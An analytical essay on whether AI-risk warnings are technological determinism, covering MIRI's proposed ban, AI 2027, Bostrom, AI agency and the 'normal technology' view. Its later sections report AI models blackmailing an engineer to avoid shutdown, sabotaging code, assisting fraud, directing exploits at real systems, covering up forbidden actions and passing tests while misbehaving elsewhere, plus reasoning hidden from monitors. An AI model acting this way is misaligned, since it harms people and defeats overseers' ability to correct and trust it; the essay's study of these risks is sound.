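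It calls for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence until researchers know how to make the technology safe. To make a ban possible, it asks governments to build an "off switch". They would identify everyone doing advanced AI work, track the hardware, confine the work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree on a chain of command for a shutdown. MIRI's chief executive told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that building the switch would not mean shutting down all AI development. It would let governments impose strict limits if they found the political will, which they do not yet have.

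MIRI thinks governments could prevent superintelligence, but that it will arrive if they do nothing. Its research leaders could not put the chance of extinction at upward of 90 percent unless they believed this.

MIRI blames companies for this. It says they are deliberately trying to make systems that pursue goals, because such systems are economically useful, and that their work on alignment often seems to serve as "a fig leaf to ward off regulation". Its example is OpenAI, which in July 2023 announced a team to work on controlling superintelligence and disbanded it ten months later.

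Other passages better support the critics' charge of determinism. MIRI says that making superintelligence safe could take several generations of researchers, and that the world is extremely unlikely to have that much time. This is close to despair, although the ban MIRI then proposes is a way to get that time.

MIRI also claims that superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone, whether the builder was a company or an army, in a democracy or a dictatorship. This is a hard version of the shaping claim, because on this view the builder's politics and intentions make no difference to the result. MIRI expects that safer methods exist in principle, so better engineering could change the outcome. But a historian who thinks that institutions determine how a machine affects a society would still disagree with MIRI.

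Yudkowsky and Soares argue the same case at book length. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a hostile response, calls their book the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom, which makes it a fair place to test the charge of determinism. The sentence behind the book's title, quoted in Lawfare, says that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. That could be true even if nobody ever builds one. A fatalist would also have no reason to try to persuade the public, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, MIRI is blunt partly because it thinks the public might rise up against AI if someone put the case clearly.

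Some sceptics give the same advice as MIRI. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with an all-powerful, malevolent computer is straightforward: "don't build one." In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) treat Pinker's remark as an argument against worrying, and observe that people who do worry also want humanity not to build such a system. They doubt this will be easy, because developers may fail to recognise a dangerous system before they build it and competitors may refuse to cooperate. No leading lab joined the pause that the 2023 letter proposed, and Swoboda and colleagues see little reason to expect more restraint when the stakes are higher. Their evidence concerns a voluntary pause, though, and labs might behave differently under a law.

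*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research until its systems surpass people at every task. It has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", which depend on whether an American oversight committee decides to slow down. Kokotajlo and colleagues present the scenario as "one of many possible futures" and say it is not a recommendation. They thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than they described. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

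Superhuman AI arrives in both endings of *AI 2027*, the race and the slowdown, which start from roughly the same premises. The scenario is still an odd example of determinism, because one committee's decision determines which ending follows. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the slowdown only after finishing the race, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a post from April 2025, describes the race as the only realistic path in the scenario and criticizes the slowdown for its "wildly optimistic miracles". Even the slowdown is not very hopeful, since Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, describe the two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

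Critics who complain of missing decision-makers are partly right about this story. OpenBrain chooses to automate its research and China's leader chooses to nationalise his country's AI research, but very few people make the story's many decisions. In late 2026, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington, yet OpenBrain is training its next model by January. This may be a realistic forecast of who will have power, but it could also leave readers thinking that voters have no part to play.

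In July 2026, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published a sequel, *AI 2040*, about what it thinks should happen. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act decisively, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Rodriguez and Cox describe a verified deal between the two countries to ban runaway "intelligence explosions", in which AI rapidly improves itself. During the cautious decade that follows, people solve alignment and spread control of the technology more widely.

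Critics still repeated the charge of determinism. Semafor reported that accelerationists dismissed the "doomer" notion that superintelligent AI will inevitably destroy humanity. But the plan is meant to explain how people could avoid that outcome, so it assumes the outcome is not inevitable.

The plan is more open to criticism for assuming that superintelligence will arrive at all. Axios' *First look* (2026), a report on the essay, summarised the researchers as saying that people can't stave off superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. If that is their view, they accept an autonomy claim about whether superintelligence arrives but reject one about when. But the wording is Axios's, and the group may plan to build superintelligence in 2040 because it wants the benefits, not because it thinks superintelligence is unavoidable. Kokotajlo told Semafor that "we're not exactly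 de-growthers" and that anyone who wants the abundance has to avoid the risks.

### Bostrom's conjecture

Critics could find better evidence in an older essay, *The Future of Humanity* (2009), in which Bostrom proposed what he called the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities ..." According to EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, Bostrom restated the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that Oldenburg and Papyshev cite when they say he treats AGI as unavoidable.

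Bostrom explains the conjecture by comparing research to pouring sand into a large box. Where people pour determines which piles rise first, but if they keep pouring, the whole box fills up. Similarly, funding determines which capabilities people get first. The neglected ones come later, either by an indirect route or because general progress has made them so easy that even a tiny effort succeeds.

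This is an autonomy claim about the long run. If superintelligence is possible and counts as an important basic capability, the conjecture implies that somebody will eventually build it as long as scientific and technological effort as a whole continues. A ban on AI research would not change this, because other research would continue. Grba's complaint that these scholars consider it impossible to stop a technology fits this essay much better than MIRI.

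Bostrom still distances himself from determinism. He says nobody has to accept a strong form of it to see that technology does much to set the rules by which civilisation operates. He allows that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time and place, or not at all. The conjecture gives no dates, and he says its effects would depend on the order in which technologies arrive, on laws and cultures, on individual choices and on chance. He adds that people may obtain a capability and never use it. Someone who believes the conjecture therefore has good reason to care about policy, and might, for instance, try to ensure that ways of controlling powerful AI are developed before powerful AI itself.

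The possibility of never using a capability is less reassuring for superintelligence than for most inventions. A country can keep nuclear weapons for decades without firing one. But if MIRI is right, anyone who builds a superintelligence with today's methods will lose control of it, so there may be little difference between having one and using it.

Bostrom gives two ways in which the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be too difficult to develop with any amount of effort, or people might never develop a technology that they could, even though science continued. An effective permanent ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second, so anyone who applies the conjecture to superintelligence assumes that no such ban would last. The comparison with sand makes this assumption look safer than it is, because sand runs into an empty corner by itself, whereas research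 needs people, equipment and money, all of which governments can withhold. Bostrom would presumably reply that the effort required keeps shrinking, so the ban becomes harder to enforce every decade, but the comparison can't show whether a ban would eventually fail.

### Does the warning distract from present harms?

Critics also say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. This objection is separate from the charge of determinism, because a warning can distract from other problems even if the danger is real and preventable.

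An editorial in *Nature* in June 2023 argued that doomsday stories encourage countries to race each other in AI and let a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate about regulation. The philosopher David Thorstad wrote in 2024 that companies use these stories to look concerned about safety, and that politicians use them to hide their failure to deal with present problems. Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, has called the warnings a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies.

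Swoboda and colleagues combine such statements into one argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. It supposedly does this by increasing hype and investment, letting executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, helping companies direct the discussion toward the future, and leading politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take attention away from anything else.

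They accept that investment rose, with funding for generative AI growing nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT better explains this growth and also explains the growth in worry. Tobacco and energy executives also had great influence over policy, but they usually played risks down. Companies still respond to present harms that damage their brands. Google, for example, took an image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures.

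The evidence on lawmakers comes from the United States. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that Google search interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown and that organisations in the field were still receiving funding. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported.

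Swoboda and colleagues show that supporters have not proved that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but they don't offer enough evidence to prove the claim false. Attention to present harms can grow and still be smaller than it would have been if nobody had talked about extinction. Measuring that difference would require comparing places or periods that were alike except for the warnings, and a few bills and a graph of searches cannot replace such a comparison. Swoboda and colleagues also say that they wanted to assess a plausible line of reasoning more than to reproduce any critic's exact view, so Thorstad or Gebru might defend a stronger version. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. That is no reason to reject the analysis, but it is the same sort of interest that critics point to in AI companies.

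Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. A regulator who worries mostly about discrimination might make companies remove biased and abusive material from their training data, while one who worries mostly about extinction might think this does nothing to reduce that risk. Because work on both problems would draw on the same budget and staff, a regulator may have to choose between them.

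## Technology as a historical force and AI systems that act

Writers on technology have used "agency" in two senses. Historical agency is the power to drive history, which some of them attributed to Technology as a whole. AI agency is the capacity of a particular AI system to pursue goals over many steps with little human direction. MIRI's warning depends on the claim that a machine might itself pursue goals. Critics often treat this claim as the worst kind of determinism, but a person can believe in AI agency and still think that historical agency is a myth.

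### Technology with a capital T

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe gives Ellul, Mumford and Winner as examples of scholars who credited technology with agency. Mumford wrote of "the Machine", which drives society while people serve as its cogs. Ellul thought that people still choose, but under pressure to use the most efficient method. Winner wrote a book on the idea, *Autonomous Technology: Technics-out-of-Control as a Theme in Political Thought* (1977).

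Theories of technology as a historical force did not require machines that could plan. Mumford later argued that the first "machine" was the organisation of labour with which the Egyptians built the pyramids, and that its moving parts were people. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg's *From Essentialism to Constructivism* groups Ellul with theorists who think that tools are never neutral, because how people do things determines who they become. A way of working can change people like this without intending anything, and nobody could ask Ellul's "technique" about its plans or switch it off.

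Leo Marx, in *Technology* (2010), explained how such an abstraction came to look like an actor. The word "technology" in its modern sense was rare before 1900. People spoke of machines and "the mechanic arts", but those terms stopped fitting once the typical invention was a large system such as the railroad. The locomotive was an essential but fairly small part of a system that also included track, bridges and signals, a company with a great deal of capital, specialised engineering knowledge, a workforce that kept the trains running day and night, and rules about track gauges and time zones. "Technology" became a word for all of this, so a speaker could say that technology had changed the country without saying who had done what. By 1906 Veblen was calling machine technology a cultural force. He also wrote that the machine makes the workman adapt to the work, though one could equally say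 that the factory owner did this by buying the machine and setting the hours.

Leo Marx answered that "technology, as such, makes nothing happen." In a passage that The New Atlantis quotes, he objected that treating machines as causes diverts attention from the economic and political relations responsible for a change. He also thought the habit makes citizens feel powerless while relieving them of difficult decisions. The words "as such" limit his claim to technology in general, which is a category and can't cause anything. Without them the claim would be too strong, since particular railroads and bridges do have effects, as when a low bridge stops buses.

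In *Technology as "an all-purpose agent of change"*, the media scholar Nathan Schneider says his students talk about technology as a god-like force, and he advises them to avoid the word and name the particular thing they mean. He has seen vagueness do harm, as when Uber got around taxi regulations because people treated it as an app. He sees the same vagueness in hopes that data centres will solve a climate problem that politicians could not, and in fears of rogue AI that draw attention away from the politics of arms races. He does not say that people should ignore existential risk.

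His rule works well on most sentences about AI. "AI is replacing illustrators" becomes "these publishers have stopped hiring illustrators and use this program instead", which no longer treats AI as a mysterious force. But some AI programs choose their own next step, so a sentence that names the particular program still describes a technology that acts.

### Four test cases

How much agency something has depends on whether it has a goal, how many steps it can take towards that goal, whether it can find another way when one fails, and how often somebody has to tell it what to do.

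A thermostat has a kind of goal, the temperature set on its dial, and works without supervision. But it has only one measurement and one response. If somebody leaves a window open, it will run the boiler all night because it can't detect the open window or close it. Calling a thermostat an agent is harmless but adds nothing to a description of its wiring.

A corporation can pursue a plan for decades, through several complete changes of staff, and find a new supplier when the old one goes bankrupt. This makes it hard to maintain that abstractions never act, because a corporation is not a physical object like its headquarters. Unlike Technology, it has a budget and a procedure for making decisions, so outsiders can find out what it has decided and sue it. It also acts mainly through people, any of whom can refuse an order, tell a journalist or resign.

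A recommendation algorithm chooses which posts or videos a user sees next. Dafoe thinks the design of these algorithms has profound effects on public debate, yet a simple one has very little agency. It estimates how likely the user is to click on each item and shows the most likely ones. Engineers chose clicks as the measure and could choose another. More elaborate versions choose items now to influence what the user watches later, which gives them somewhat more agency. Even the simple version can change how millions of people argue, so the claim that AI will strongly shape society does not depend on AI having agency.

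A team of AI agents is harder to describe without words like "plan" and "try". In August 2026, dozens of agents running on Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. The agents followed a simplified version of it and wrote their proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The work took 11 days, while mathematicians had expected it to take years. Anthropic counts 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code in the result.

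People gave little direction. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, occasionally sent instructions, such as a note that one topic "sounds high priority". According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, people wrote no mathematics and no code beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

The agents chose what to prove next from a shared map of which theorems depended on which. On the fifth day, after one approach to a step had stalled, an agent found an algebraic one instead. Agents usually checked one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them, and caught several false ones early. On the eleventh day, an agent reported that it had approved a false lemma while reviewing. Another agent had found the counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued about. That evening, after the agents proved the last theorem, a staff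 member asked whether the whole proof was formalised. An agent replied that the proof still needed an independent recheck.

The agents showed substantial agency. People set their goal, but a builder who puts up the house a client asked for is still acting. Whether the agents were conscious makes no difference here, because the record shows them planning, checking and changing course.

The task suited the agents unusually well because Lean could check whether a proof was correct, and few jobs outside mathematics can be checked so reliably. Even so, their first attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together. They succeeded after the team moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and his collaborators at Columbia University had designed to maintain the map of theorems. These limits may not last long. By November, Business Today's *Anthropic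 launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reported that 1,000 agents on a newer model had done the same job in 30 hours.

The proof has changed very little outside mathematics, and perhaps not much inside it. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to lead a human effort to formalise the theorem, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. So although the Fermat agents have far more agency than a recommendation algorithm, they have so far had much less influence on how people live.

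### Is crediting AI with agency a form of determinism?

In *The problem with AI apocalypticism*, an essay published in the British magazine Spiked in June 2023, Norman Lewis wrote that experts who believe AI will develop its own agency are "indulging in an extreme form of technological determinism". He argued that technologies change society only when people adopt them and adapt them to their needs. People who fear AI forget this, he said, and see machines as agents and humans as passive objects. He blamed an elite that has lost faith in humanity. He contrasted this elite with the Soviet novelist Vasily Grossman, who lived through the Second World War and could still imagine a thinking machine that wrote poems and felt pity for a sick puppy.

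Lewis defines determinism as the assumption that technology alone determines how society develops. Someone can believe that AI systems can act without accepting that assumption. Employees can act, but it doesn't follow that they alone determine what happens to a firm. An AI agent would be one more actor among governments, companies and voters, and its influence would depend on its abilities and on what the others let it do.

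Lewis's own examples also weaken his charge that these experts think humans are powerless, since he complains that they have called for a pause in training, met officials at the White House and encouraged a mass of new legislation. He relied on the technology of 2023, when he described ChatGPT as regurgitating language without understanding a word. The Fermat agents, whatever they understood, produced a proof that a computer could check, which nobody can do by repeating text. Lewis is right about adoption, at least so far, since somebody at Anthropic had to start the Fermat run and pay for the computers.

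The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson and the computer scientist Mario Verdicchio argued in *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017) that calling machines "autonomous" confuses people. Engineers may mean only that a program runs without an operator, but the word suggests free choice to the public because of how it is applied to human beings. Johnson and Verdicchio also described a "sociotechnical blindness", a failure to see the people who are essential at every stage of an AI system's design and use. They attributed much of the fear of uncontrollable AI to this blindness.

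Some evidence suggests that academic writing on existential risk has this fault. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and found that most described AI in human terms, while few discussed infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Some defined AI by consciousness or sentience, and one predicted that it would develop motives as it became aware of its own mortality. However, the review did not cover blogs, books and commentaries, which Bareis and colleagues note dominate this debate. MIRI's argument, for instance, concerns the persistent pursuit of goals and does not require a machine to have an inner life.

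It is easy to leave people out of an account of the Fermat proof. "Claude proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days" omits Wiles, the three mathematicians who wrote the simplified version of his proof, and the four people whom DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia, credits with building Prove2Me. It also omits the contributors to Mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs, and to the human projects from which the agents adapted 106 files. A full account of how the proof came about needs to include all these people. It also needs to include the agents, because the agents, not these people, found the algebraic route on the fifth day and the counterexample on the eleventh.

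Leo Marx showed that "technology" is too vague a category to do anything. His argument does not rule out AI agency, because it does not apply to a particular group of programs running on particular computers from 7 to 17 August. Similarly, a historian can refuse to say that "Finance" caused a crash and still say that one bank's traders sold bad loans. Anyone who denies that AI systems are agents, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, therefore needs evidence about those systems, which the history of the word "technology" does not provide.

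This reply refutes a bad argument against AI agency, but it does not show that any particular system has much agency. Showing that requires evidence about each system, like the Fermat record. People who warn about AI can also make the mistake that Leo Marx described. "AI will turn on us" treats many different programs, owned by rival companies, as one actor with one purpose. Schneider's rule is just as useful here, because a warning is easier to assess when people specify which system might turn on us, who would be running it and what it could reach.

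AI agency also does not support the autonomy claim, because how a system would act once built has no direct bearing on whether anyone has to build it.

### Who is responsible for what an agent does

Johnson and Verdicchio's argument also matters in practice, because if people come to think of AI systems as agents, a company whose product does harm might blame the AI. The law already deals with a similar excuse. In many countries, courts can hold an employer liable for harm that an employee does in the course of the job, without denying that the employee made a decision. Legislators could make the owners of AI agents liable in much the same way.

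Developers also train AI agents, which gives them a kind of influence that employers don't have over staff. Anthropic had earlier placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and found that some would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour in Claude. They concluded that the main problem was that nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of chat, in which the model had no tools to act with. In a dramatic story where it did have tools, the model seemed to revert to expectations about AI from the text it first learned from, which probably included a lot of science fiction.

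They then compared remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that misbehaved 22 percent of the time on average across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the examples included the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of them brought it to about 1 percent. Another set, in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, did equally well with about one twenty-eighth as much text, although it contained no situations like those in the tests. Much of the benefit came from a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19 percent.

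Editing some training examples differently greatly changed how often a model would blackmail or sabotage someone in a test. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which statement of principles they had learned about beforehand. People at a company make these decisions, and others can ask them to justify their choices.

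But the influence is incomplete. Kutasov and colleagues found that training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but did not reduce misconduct in separate audits, so such training could hide a problem instead of fixing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test.

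Training on documents about good and bad AI behaviour has also had mixed results. In Anthropic's experiments, documents about the constitution, combined with stories of admirable AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, and the benefits of such documents persisted through later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports much less success. On realistic tests, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored about the same as one trained on documents about misaligned AIs. The companies used different models and documents, which may explain the difference, but a developer can't safely assume the better result will apply to its next model.

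Failures have continued in newer systems. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe experiments in which leading models sabotaged code and assisted fraud. Incidents have also happened outside experiments. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey's team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, and its investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey is also concerned that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more.

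Anthropic did not want its models to do these things, but it chose their training and knows that such training can fail in unfamiliar situations. It is therefore responsible for taking a known risk. A customer who gives an agent passwords and leaves it unsupervised may share the blame. Johnson and Verdicchio are right that there are always people to hold responsible. Those people may not be able to stop what they started, but they are still responsible for all the damage it does.

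## The "normal technology" view and its denial of AI agency

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute covers how quickly people put inventions to use, how they can keep control of advanced AI, what risks it poses and how governments should respond. It gives only half a sentence to rejecting the idea of AI as an agent. They mean "AI is normal technology" as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it. They call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and think keeping control requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. The view is their median expectation, with no probabilities attached, and they describe it as a worldview that they have not tried to defend against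 every objection.

### Why they expect slow change

Their argument starts from the theory of how innovations diffuse, or spread. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, and people then take up those products. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference divide this last stage into early adoption and adaptation. In the slides' example, the method is the large language model, the product is an AI code editor, early adopters make simple apps for themselves, and adaptation brings "extreme personalization". Most of the effects on society come at the end of this process, so a sudden advance in methods need not cause a sudden change in anything else.

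Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why the later stages take time. Mistakes do more harm outside the laboratory. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop of practice and improvement, but it took them over two decades because safety concerns limited how much driving they could add in each round. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is also unwritten, so an AI system can't learn it by reading. And finding out whether a drug or an economic policy works can require experiments on people, which societies limit for good reason.

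Their main historical case is the electrification of factories. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos made little visible difference to productivity. Electricity alone did not make factories much more efficient. The gains came after owners had redesigned whole factories around the production line, given workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people.

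Narayanan and Kapoor distrust AI test scores for a related reason. They think the tasks that are easiest to measure are usually the least typical of professional work. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests memory of the law, which is what language models do best. Preparing a legal filing takes judgement and has no single right answer to score.

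The early adoption of generative AI seems to count against their view. Within two years of the first mass-market product, 40 percent of American adults had used it, while personal computers took three years to reach 20 percent. They reply that computers were expensive and that the comparison ignores how many hours people spend using each technology. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives more evidence of limited use. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users tried them on any given day. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to about 12 percent in 2024.

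They also changed their minds about the feeling that AI is arriving like a tsunami. They had dismissed it as a cognitive bias, but now think it has a real cause. People started using the internet gradually, as computers became cheaper and more websites appeared. New AI features reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them, even if they usually decide not to.

### Capability, power and control

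People who worry about superintelligence expect very capable AI systems to gain power, so they focus on giving those systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that this must give AI systems more power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, and don't think it is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people using AI. They would therefore keep control by limiting what AI systems can do in the world.

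Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every decision an AI system makes. They argue that either the reviewer would approve decisions without scrutiny, or the company would lose business to a competitor that skips the review. They prefer methods that engineers already use elsewhere, such as auditing a system before anyone relies on it, monitoring it afterwards, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it passes a set limit. Another is the principle of "least privilege", which gives a program only the access its task requires. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of this kind of supervision, much as many factory workers now operate and monitor machines.

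They expect market forces to do the most to keep AI under control, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Their example is again the self-driving car. Waymo was cautious and leads the industry on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. They concede that social media turned out differently, because it is much harder to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm than a crash to a car.

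None of these controls requires AI to lack agency. A bank limits how much its clerks can transfer because clerks are agents and might steal. A team of AI agents like the one that proved Fermat's Last Theorem could plan for days and still be unable to reach anything outside its project. Narayanan and Kapoor's view could therefore still be right if AI systems pursue goals, but it would be harder to defend if those systems could get access that nobody meant to give them. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed exploits at real people and systems, which is evidence that this can happen, though on a scale far below catastrophe.

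### How they treat catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor consider accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment. They leave out military AI because it involves secret capabilities and needs a separate analysis. That is a big omission from an argument that people will stay in control.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often lacks the context to determine whether a request is harmful. A request for a persuasive email, for example, can be identical whether the email is for an advertising campaign or a fraud. They would put the main defences outside the model, in email filters, browsers and staff training. Against biological weapons, they would screen purchases of dangerous materials, which works whether or not the buyer used AI.

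Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research might show whether it is. They put it in the same category as the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and more measurements could settle the question. Nobody can measure the chance of nuclear war in the same way, because it depends on events that have not happened yet.

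Uncertainty about the asteroid was safer to resolve than uncertainty about AI, though, because astronomers could watch YR4 from a distance. If MIRI is right that developers have to succeed on the first critical try, people might find out whether the risk was real only when the catastrophe happens. Calling a risk speculative describes how much people know about it, but doesn't tell them whether to take precautions while they find out.

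Narayanan and Kapoor also argue directly that the risk is small. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources to do so. They answer that nobody would give such a system important work, because it would fail much easier tests first. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They acknowledge that a system might behave well only until it has enough power, and that leading models have already shown some deception. But they regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can detect it by looking inside a model and by using other AI systems.

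This argument holds only if good behaviour in small matters predicts good behaviour in large ones. Anthropic's experience with Claude is discouraging. Training Claude on cases resembling a test improved its score on that test but did not reduce misconduct in separate audits. A company could promote an AI system each time it passes a test and learn mainly that it is good at those tests. But the audits did find the misconduct, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that better testing helps.

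### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect experts to agree about these risks soon, so they look for policies that would help no matter who is right. Their overall approach is to build resilience, a society's capacity to take a shock and keep working, by preparing ahead of time to limit the damage.

They divide such policies into four groups. The first protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets. The second builds knowledge and skill, for instance by funding research on risk and hiring technical experts into government. The third includes early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They think these three would help whatever AI turns out to be. The fourth promotes competition, including through openly released models, and spreads authority among many regulators. They admit that this one could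 make a superintelligence harder to control, and advise governments to pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course. That would be only partly possible with open models, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

They oppose nonproliferation policies, which use licences, export controls or bans on open models to limit who can obtain powerful AI. The worldwide halt that MIRI wants would be an extreme case. They argue that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. They also argue that if only a few firms supplied AI, one flaw could affect everybody, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Their moral objection is that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their position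 seems to have changed little since. *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, includes "Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?" from May 2026, subtitled "Let's not skip the hard work of AI governance".

### What the view rejects and what it keeps

The argument against nonproliferation is a kind of autonomy claim, because if capable AI will spread whatever governments reasonably do, they have little control over its development. Dally made much the same claim when he told the Senate that the genie was out of the bottle. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the claim only to development. In the formula for P(catastrophe), they think policy can do little about P(built) but a great deal about P(catastrophe if built). MIRI thinks nearly the reverse, that governments could prevent superintelligence but nobody could make it safe with present methods.

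On the "normal technology" view, AI will strongly shape society, with effects on the scale of electricity's, but no one could work out those effects from the technology alone. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that social effects emerge from complicated interactions between technology and people. AI companions and the mental harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while AI manipulation of elections, which many had predicted, had not materialised when the guide was written. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of AI technology proved "eerily accurate", but his predictions about its social impact were mostly not accurate. The view rejects the law-like determinism that Bimber described but fits his unintended-consequences account.

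They reject fatalism. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk in Persuasion, Narayanan said that people have "a lot of collective agency" over how AI will change professions, the economy and democracy. He also said that existential threats were a valid worry and that he was glad people were researching them.

Denying AI agency therefore rules out only disasters in which a system pursues goals that nobody wants it to pursue. Terrorists, reckless companies and authoritarian governments would still have a technology as powerful as electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this. They list mass surveillance, concentrated power and the decline of democracy among the harms that matter more if AI is normal, though they think such harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They also imagine a company whose agent runs nearly every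 consumer device and causes a catastrophic loss of data.

"AI as Normal Technology" presents slow diffusion as a tendency that policy can alter, rather than a law of history. It says that diffusion "occurs over decades, not years", but it attributes this to social causes, such as habits, regulations and the layout of factories, and argues that governments can change the pace. For example, an American law of 2000 that made electronic signatures valid helped online commerce to grow, and clear rules for small drones in 2016 led many more people to register and fly them.

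The tendency is based on very few cases, mainly electricity, computers and the internet. Electrification was slow because people had to reorganise their work around the new motors, and the motors couldn't help with that. An AI agent might be able to redesign a workflow, rewrite the old software and train the staff. It would still have to deal with regulators, safety trials and knowledge that its colleagues never wrote down, so some of the delay would remain, though we can't tell how much from the history of electrification.

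The phrase "can and should remain in control" also expresses both a possibility and an aim. Neither implies that people *will* remain in control, which Narayanan and Kapoor predict separately. They acknowledge that their view is as much a prescription as a prediction, and say that human choices could bring about radically different futures, even the one in *AI 2027*. If so, their prediction depends partly on whether people take their advice. If people ignored the advice and lost control, the prediction would have failed, but the advice might still have been good. The two also need separate evidence, since a record of firms controlling AI well would support the prediction, while the case for resilience depends on how well such policies work when governments try them.

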